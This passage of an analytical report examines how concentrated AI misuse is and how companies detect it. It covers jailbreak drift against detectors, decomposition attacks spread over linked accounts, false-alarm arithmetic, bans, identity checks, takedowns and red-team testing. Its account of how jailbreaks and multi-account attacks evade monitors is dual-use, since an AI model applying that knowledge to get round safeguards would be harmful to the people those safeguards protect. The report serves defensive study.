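The evidence supports the claim about discovery better than the other two, at least for reliable jailbreaks of the best-defended models. Professional testers need hours to find one, companies have offered large bounties for them, and Boko Haram's commanders describe learning from a small number of visiting trainers. Wrapper services also let many customers use one person's jailbreak.

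The claim that jailbreak discovery is concentrated among a few people is much weaker for models with poor safeguards, since many people can get past those without help. The small core of forum users who kept improving prompts in 2023 also shared less than a fifth of the prompts researchers collected. Almost none of the evidence for the claim comes from records of banned accounts.

The published evidence does not support the claim that a few people cause most of the harm, because nobody has added up the damage from AI misuse and traced it to individuals. Users probably don't all do equal damage, and GTG-1002 shows that a single group can be far more dangerous than a typical user. Anthropic's risk scores are the closest available measure. They suggest that the share of medium-risk users is growing and that danger is only weakly linked to technical skill, so a company that watched only its most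 expert users would probably miss many dangerous ones.

Nobody outside the AI companies can say whether a few people send most of the harmful requests, because the companies have not published the figures. Research on crime and forums suggests this is likely. If misuse were as concentrated as crime is, on average, among ordinary offenders, the most active 10% of malicious users would send about 41% of the harmful requests, and automation could push that share much higher.

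A company could measure whether misuse concentrates in a few people by taking all the requests its safeguards flagged over a year, linking accounts that seemed to belong to the same person, and setting aside those that looked like resellers. It could then publish the share of flagged requests that came from the busiest 1% and 10% of the remaining users, with separate totals for the resellers. It would not need to name anyone or reveal any prompts.

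## What this means for monitoring accounts and detecting abuse

An AI company must decide how to handle suspicious users long before anyone knows how concentrated misuse is. It can judge a single request, a whole conversation, an account, a group of accounts that seem linked, or a reseller. Looking at more activity together reveals more of the organised misuse, but it also means searching the conversations of more innocent people.

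### What each level catches

| What the company judges | What it catches best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A request | Known jailbreaks that many people copy | New jailbreaks, and requests that look harmless alone |
| A conversation | Persistence after refusals | Projects that continue in other conversations |
| An account | Long projects by one user or one unit | Partners who use other accounts |
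| A linked group of accounts | Units with several accounts, and pupils who share methods | Groups whose accounts have no visible connection |
| A reseller | A supplier with many customers | Which of the customers meant harm |

Trainers are the hardest to find because their pupils type the requests. The foreigners who taught Boko Haram's commanders may appear in company records only through the accounts they helped open. An AI unit is easier to find because it puts many people's questions through a few accounts. With a wrapper service, the company sees the operator's accounts, and closing them cuts off every customer until the operator opens new ones.

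Companies still need to block individual requests, because they usually review accounts after the model has answered. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic now immediately blocks some hacking requests, including requests to develop ransomware, on its most capable models.

### Keeping up with new jailbreaks

A detector that blocks known jailbreaks becomes less useful as people switch to new ones. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how fast this happens, using 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023.

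About 900 of the jailbreaks came from the dataset that Shen and colleagues gathered from forums and prompt websites. Only about a third of the prompts that Piet's team took from it were universal jailbreaks. Many of the others were long role-play stories written to get one kind of content, so people may have been sharing fewer reusable jailbreaks than counts of "jailbreaks" posted online suggest.

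The researchers generated the other 3,000 from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted on prompts. For each day they simulated ten people choosing a prompt. Each was equally likely to be a novice or an experienced user, and chose prompt i with probability:

w_i / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_m)

Here m is the number of prompts on the site and w_i is the weight of prompt i. For a novice, the weight is the prompt's net votes (votes for minus votes against), because novices tend to find prompts that are already well known. For an experienced user, it is how fast the prompt's net votes are rising, because experienced users follow the latest methods. Negative values count as zero.

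Suppose one prompt has 900 net votes and gains one a day, while another has 100 and gains nine a day. A novice chooses the first prompt 90% of the time, and an experienced user chooses the second 90% of the time.

Piet's team trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. They compared it with a detector they retrained every week, setting both to raise a false alarm on one harmless prompt in a thousand. Over the whole period, the fixed detector missed 4.2% of jailbreaks and the retrained one missed 0.3%.

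Retraining also took little human labour. After the first month, the detector trained on its own labels for new prompts, and it did as well as one trained on correct labels. This worked only because jailbreaks changed gradually. When the researchers tried two kinds of software-generated jailbreak unlike anything in the training data, the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of those that produced harmful answers. A second method, which tests what a suspicious prompt does to a model, caught 51% and 79%.

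Both simulated users copy prompts that other people wrote, so the results are good evidence about recipes in public circulation but little evidence about a skilled person who keeps a recipe private. The researchers also assumed that novices and experienced users were equally common and that attackers would not adapt to the detector. Since late 2024, forum users have complained that jailbreaks last only days, so weekly retraining may now be too slow.

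The study suggests that public sharing helps defenders. Each copy of a popular prompt gives the company another chance to recognise it. A recipe that a trainer teaches to 30 commanders gives the company far fewer examples to learn from.

### Misuse across conversations and accounts

Some harmful projects are hard to recognise from any one conversation. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compared ways of detecting them on 336 test scenarios. A detector that judged each conversation separately caught only 44.6% of the misuse, though 96.2% of its alarms were correct. The paper's own detector, which considers an account's whole history, caught 75%.

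Isak and Dressman's detector uses what the model has produced for a user and ignores the purpose the user gives. This matters because Tech Against Terrorism found that a false excuse makes a model much more likely to comply. The detector also shows a human reviewer which parts of a harmful project the user has obtained, which is easier to check than a score alone. But it tracks only one account at a time, and Isak and Dressman leave misuse across several accounts to future work.

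In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for that harder problem. It scores each request in the usual way and groups related activity from different users. A language model then examines a group only when there is enough evidence to justify running the model. In simulations, the monitor caught attacks spread over several accounts about 30% earlier than ordinary monitors, and added almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

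Catching an attack early matters because banning a user the next morning doesn't take back an answer they already have. But the monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. Brown's team tested it with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each malicious one, and a large AI company probably has thousands.

The team also spent two months trying to defeat the monitor and found that it caught ordinary jailbreaks too, because attackers reused versions of the same ones on different accounts. Sharing jailbreaks saves malicious users work, but it can also make them easier to link to one another.

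Detecting misuse spread across several accounts depends on the company being able to link them. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, found that without reliable linking, none of the ten defences they tested stopped such misuse while keeping false blocks low.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people if malicious users are rare. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The share of its flags that are correct is:

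(d × m) / (d × m + f × h)

Here d is the detection rate, m the number of malicious accounts, f the false-alarm rate and h the number of harmless accounts. The detector correctly flags 990 accounts and wrongly flags 9,999, so only 9% of its flags are right:

990 / (990 + 9,999) ≈ 0.09

If the company banned everyone it flagged, it would ban about ten innocent users for every malicious one. Catching the last 1% of malicious accounts would add only ten correct flags. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove about 9,000 wrong flags, and half of the remaining flags would be correct.

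Published accuracy figures can hide this problem. Isak and Dressman used a balanced test, with about as many harmless scenarios as harmful ones. Their figures imply that about 95% of their detector's alarms were correct and that it wrongly flagged roughly 3.5% of the harmless scenarios. At that rate, a company with 10 million harmless accounts would wrongly flag about 350,000 of them. The real number would probably be lower, because some of the harmless scenarios were failed attacks, which are harder to tell from misuse than ordinary conversations are.

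Other methods do worse. *TwinGate* (2026) reports that one simple method of judging requests together wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless ones, and calls the method practically unusable.

A flag therefore justifies a closer look, but seldom a ban. A large company could review 11,000 accounts, but its reviewers would have to read many innocent people's conversations to find the 990 malicious ones.

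### What linking accounts adds

Linking accounts can make flags much more reliable when malicious users work in groups. Suppose the 1,000 malicious accounts belong to 100 groups of ten, and the company can connect the accounts in each group. Suppose also that 5% of harmless accounts are linked to one other account, for instance because two colleagues opened them. The company now acts only when its detector flags at least two linked accounts.

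Nearly all of the 990 malicious accounts that it flagged still qualify, because each has nine partners that are also likely to set off an alarm. Of the 10,000 or so false alarms, only about 500 involve a linked account. Colleagues often do similar work, so suppose that the second account also sets off an alarm in one case out of five. That leaves 100 false alarms:

990 / (990 + 100) ≈ 0.91

The share of correct flags has risen from 9% to 91%. The company could also make its detector more cautious. A detector that caught only half of malicious accounts would still flag at least two accounts in almost 99% of these groups, if its mistakes on different accounts were independent.

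Linking accounts helps less if many malicious users work alone. If half of the 1,000 each have a single unlinked account, the rule finds about 495 accounts in groups and misses everyone else. The detector also flags about 495 of the lone users, but it raises some 9,900 false alarms as well, so fewer than 5% of those flags are correct. Linking is therefore most useful against AI units and sellers, and does little to find lone attackers.

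Links between accounts can also be misleading. A reseller's customers may never have met, and someone who shares a subscription with a malicious user may know nothing about the misuse. A company can use links to decide whom to investigate first, but it should have evidence about each account before punishing its user.

Privacy is the most serious objection to this monitoring. To judge a user over several months, a company has to keep and search old conversations, some of which will concern illnesses, marriages or legal trouble. To find groups, it has to compare customers with one another. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026), which proposes a defence of this kind, acknowledges that it raises problems of consent, retention, access control and auditing.

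A company can make monitoring less intrusive by searching conversations automatically, keeping records for a limited time and letting staff read a conversation only after it has been flagged. Anthropic, for example, limits retention of Fable 5 data to 30 days, which may be too short to reveal a project that takes months. Some harm to privacy remains even with these limits, so the most intrusive monitoring is easiest to justify for the most dangerous subjects.

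### Bans and shared accounts

When a company is confident that a user is malicious, it can close the account. This delays a lone user and may cut off their access to the best model, but it barely affects an AI unit with spare accounts. Some resellers also promise to replace banned accounts for free.

Closing all of a group's accounts on the same day should disrupt the group more than closing them one at a time, because members can't switch to an account that is still open. But investigators may have to leave the first account open while they look for the rest, and its user may get more harmful help in the meantime. Blocking dangerous requests during the investigation reduces that risk, although an unexpected refusal may warn the user.

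Two kinds of innocent people can lose access when a company closes an account. The first are people who have had their accounts stolen. They need the company to lock out the thief and return the account, and a permanent ban would punish the victim. The second are customers of relays, most of whom seem to want lower prices or a way around a regional block. They may be breaking the company's rules, but not in a way that endangers anyone.

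A company can refuse a relay's harmful requests and leave the account open, which spares ordinary customers but lets the reseller stay in business. Closing the account is more reasonable if the reseller uses stolen access, advertises jailbreaks or keeps sending dangerous requests. If the relay mostly serves programmers, closing it may inconvenience hundreds of people while the one malicious customer moves to a rival.

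### Identity checks

Identity checks make bans more effective, because a user who has to show a government document cannot quickly open many new accounts. They also make it easier to tell when several accounts belong to the same person. Anthropic has announced such checks for some new customers.

Identity checks are much less effective against stolen accounts, because the real owner has already passed them. An armed group can also ask a supporter with genuine documents to open an account, as the Islamic State's contacts outside Nigeria may have done for Boko Haram's units.

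Sun and colleagues note that strong identity checks reduce access and privacy. People without suitable documents would lose the service, and a dissident might reasonably hesitate to link a passport to questions about the government. The company would also hold documents that criminals would like to steal.

It makes more sense to ask for identification only when someone wants the most dangerous capabilities. Providers would then require a passport from someone who wanted a model to attack computer systems, but not from a student who uses a chatbot for essays. But questions about planning an attack can come from any account, so limited checks would not prevent some of the misuse that former Boko Haram members described.

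### Vetted access for security workers

Security researchers are among the people a detector is most likely to flag by mistake, because their jobs involve writing attack software and looking for weaknesses. Blocking them would also harm the people whose systems they protect.

Guru and colleagues explain that Anthropic uses its Cyber Verification Program to handle riskier requests that both attackers and defenders make, so that approved defenders can continue their work.

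Vetting can also make the company's other flags more accurate. Suppose 6,000 of the 9,999 false alarms in the earlier example came from genuine security workers, and the company approved all of those workers. About 4,000 false alarms would remain, and the share of correct flags would rise from 9% to about 20%. The company would still need to watch approved accounts in case thieves took them over.

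A large security firm can prove what it does more easily than a student, a hobbyist or a researcher in a country where the AI company has no staff, but these people also find important weaknesses. If vetting takes months or favours well-known employers, some of them will use open-weight models instead, or stop reporting what they find. A fast appeal to a human reviewer would help people the company wrongly blocks.

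### Sharing information between companies

A user banned by one company can go to another, as Boko Haram's members did when a model refused them. Companies can make this harder by sharing indicators, details that help others recognise the same person or method. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic regularly gives partners in government and industry technical indicators, descriptions of attackers' methods and findings from investigations.

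In the Washington Examiner, Rebecca Hersman proposes a centre where AI companies and officials with security clearances could exchange information about threats. Such a centre could combine evidence that is now held separately. For example, an intelligence agency may know that a militant uses a certain email address, while only the AI company can see what he asked.

Sharing flags between companies can also spread mistakes. If a company passed on every flag in the base-rate example, 91% of the people it reported would be innocent, and a wrongly flagged researcher could lose access to every major model at once. Companies should share only cases that a person has reviewed, say how certain they are, and correct the record when an appeal succeeds.

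Companies can share jailbreak recipes with less risk to users, because a recipe need not identify anyone. Old techniques often work on new models, so a prompt that one company finds may help several others improve their safeguards. The companies would have to limit who saw it, since a leak would make a working recipe public. The slowest companies would probably benefit most, but only if they acted on the reports.

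### How long takedowns last

Companies and police can also go after the suppliers. Nobody has published a careful study of what happens to AI misuse after a wrapper service or an access reseller closes. The closest comparison is with booters, websites that charge a few dollars a month to carry out denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a website or an internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Like wrapper services, booters let people without technical skill use someone else's.

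In December 2018 the FBI took down 15 booter websites. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found that the takedowns reduced attack traffic only temporarily, and that one booter soon returned at a new web address.

Police in several countries tried again on a larger scale four years later. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines the results using visits to the seized websites, four datasets on attacks, and user discussions. Some of the researchers had helped the police with the operation, which makes their modest findings more convincing.

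| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48, about half of those operating | 11, of which nine had lost a website in December |
| Booters that returned | 25 | All 11 |
| Typical time to return (median) | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Down 20–40% for at most about six weeks | Minimal |

Attacks often decline around Christmas anyway, so the first operation may have done less than these figures suggest. Even if attacks stayed 30% lower for the full six weeks, the operation would have prevented only about 3.5% of a year's total:

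0.30 × 6 / 52 ≈ 0.035

The police did more lasting damage to particular sellers. Of the 48 websites they seized in December, 23 never came back, and at least two owners openly gave up, offering their websites and code for sale or looking for freelance work. The sellers who returned got 80–90% fewer visits on their new websites than on their old ones. But attacks recovered while visits stayed low, which suggests customers found new sellers or other methods.

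Sellers also adapted. The share of seized web addresses registered in the United States fell from 88% in the first operation to 69% in the second. When PayPal closed booters' accounts some years earlier, their income fell sharply and they switched to cryptocurrency.

Disruption should last longer for a wrapper service than for a booter, because a wrapper service needs accounts with an AI company and a working jailbreak as well as a website. The AI company also controls its own model and can patch the jailbreak on the day it closes the accounts, whereas booters often exploit badly configured machines scattered across the internet. But experts have jailbroken a well-defended model in seven hours, and a service can switch to an open-weight model even faster.

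A reasonable guess is that a determined wrapper operator would be back within days, and that total misuse would return to its earlier level within weeks. Recovery could take much longer if the jailbreak had been unusually hard to find and the company kept detecting the jailbreaks that replaced it.

### Lawsuits and warnings

Lawsuits can reach suppliers that account bans do not stop. Microsoft's case against Storm-2139 set suspected members against one another. This distrust may harm a criminal business more than losing a website, because partners rely on one another for tools, accounts and payment. But Microsoft has not shown how much misuse the case prevented, and a court in Virginia has little power over defendants in Iran.

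Warning customers is cheaper. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling people in the UK who looked for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. Vu and colleagues describe earlier research which found that the number of attacks on the UK stopped growing for six months, while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The apparent effect vanished soon after the advertisements ended, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

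The agency also set up fake booter websites in 2022. People who tried to register saw a warning that they were dealing with the police. The sites drew about 7,000 visits over two months, and forum users began telling one another to avoid such services.

Warnings of this kind might work on curious beginners who look for an uncensored chatbot. Many booter customers were young and wrongly believed they were doing nothing illegal. An advertisement will not deter an ISWAP commander, who already knows the police are after him. Fake services could also put off buyers who suspect that most criminal AI tools are scams, but an AI company would need to work with the police and take care not to entrap anyone.

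### When removing a few people works

Two large booters, which by their own counts carried out more than half of all attacks, survived both waves of the booter operations. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the police arrested the few people who mattered most.

Some of the trade also depended on a few suppliers, because certain booters rented their attack capacity to others. Among the seized websites, ten suppliers accounted for 97% of the recorded sessions in which other people's software tried to use that capacity. One customer inflated the traffic by repeating the same requests, and the figure excludes booters that the police never seized. Still, many websites can depend on a few suppliers. If AI wrapper services also share a few sources of jailbreaks or accounts, closing those sources would disrupt them more than closing the same number of websites.

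Removing a key person causes disruption only until someone can take over. The Islamic State could not quickly replace the bomb engineers it lost at Mosul, whereas customers of a wrapper service can switch to another if they know of one. About a quarter of the visitors to seized booter websites had visited more than one of them, which suggests that at least that many already knew of an alternative.

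Boko Haram falls in between, since its AI units could train their own replacements. Cutting off foreign help with accounts and payments might have slowed both factions more than arresting a trainer would. An isolated group with one self-taught expert is much more vulnerable to an arrest. If the expert has kept his methods to himself, his arrest could set the group back by months, or permanently if it needed a model that nobody else there could jailbreak.

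Investigators have reason to consider how replaceable someone is before they consider how many requests that person sends. The operator of a busy wrapper service may have a dozen rivals, while a specialist who sends one request a week may be the only person a dangerous group can turn to.

### Displacement to open-weight models

The better these measures work, the more reason malicious users have to move to open-weight models, where no company can see or ban them. That shift would make monitoring hosted models pointless only if the open model were as good for the task and as easy to use.

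Suppose a company stops 100 malicious users. Forty give up, and the other 60 move to an open-weight model that is half as useful to them. The total help the group receives falls by 70%, even though most of its members are still active. If the open-weight model were just as useful, the total would fall by only 40%.

Forum users who turned to open-weight models in 2025 found them slower and much less useful, so being driven off hosted models did reduce the help they got. This benefit will shrink for any task that open models learn to do well, and it already has for simple ones, such as finding some kinds of software flaw. Monitoring hosted models therefore improves safety most on tasks where the best closed models are clearly ahead.

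Displacement can also make a company's results look better than they are. The company will see fewer malicious accounts whether people gave up, moved to a competitor or downloaded a model. To tell these apart, someone has to keep watching forums and markets and interviewing former members of armed groups.

### Testing against coached groups

Juelich told HSToday that governments, companies and researchers should test their systems against "trained groups that share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back". Such tests could show whether the methods Boko Haram's members learned would defeat the latest safeguards, which her own study could not establish.

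A realistic test would give a team an experienced coach, several accounts and a few weeks. The company's ordinary monitoring staff would not know which accounts belonged to the team. Afterwards the testers would reveal all of them, and the company would measure how many it had found, how many it had correctly connected, and how much harmful help the team had received before losing access. The company should also count the innocent users it blocked, because it could catch every tester by banning far too many people.

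Of the published studies, the one by Brown and colleagues comes closest to this. They spent two months attacking their own monitor, and the exercise led to improvements. Their testers knew exactly how the monitor worked, which real attackers would not. But they worked with simulated traffic and a research system. Only an AI company can test its live safeguards among millions of real customers, and it would have to use harmless stand-ins for dangerous requests.

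Several companies could run a joint test, in which the team is allowed to move from one company's model to another's, to see whether shared indicators arrive in time to be useful. If the second company learned of the team only after the team had finished its project, the companies would know to share faster.
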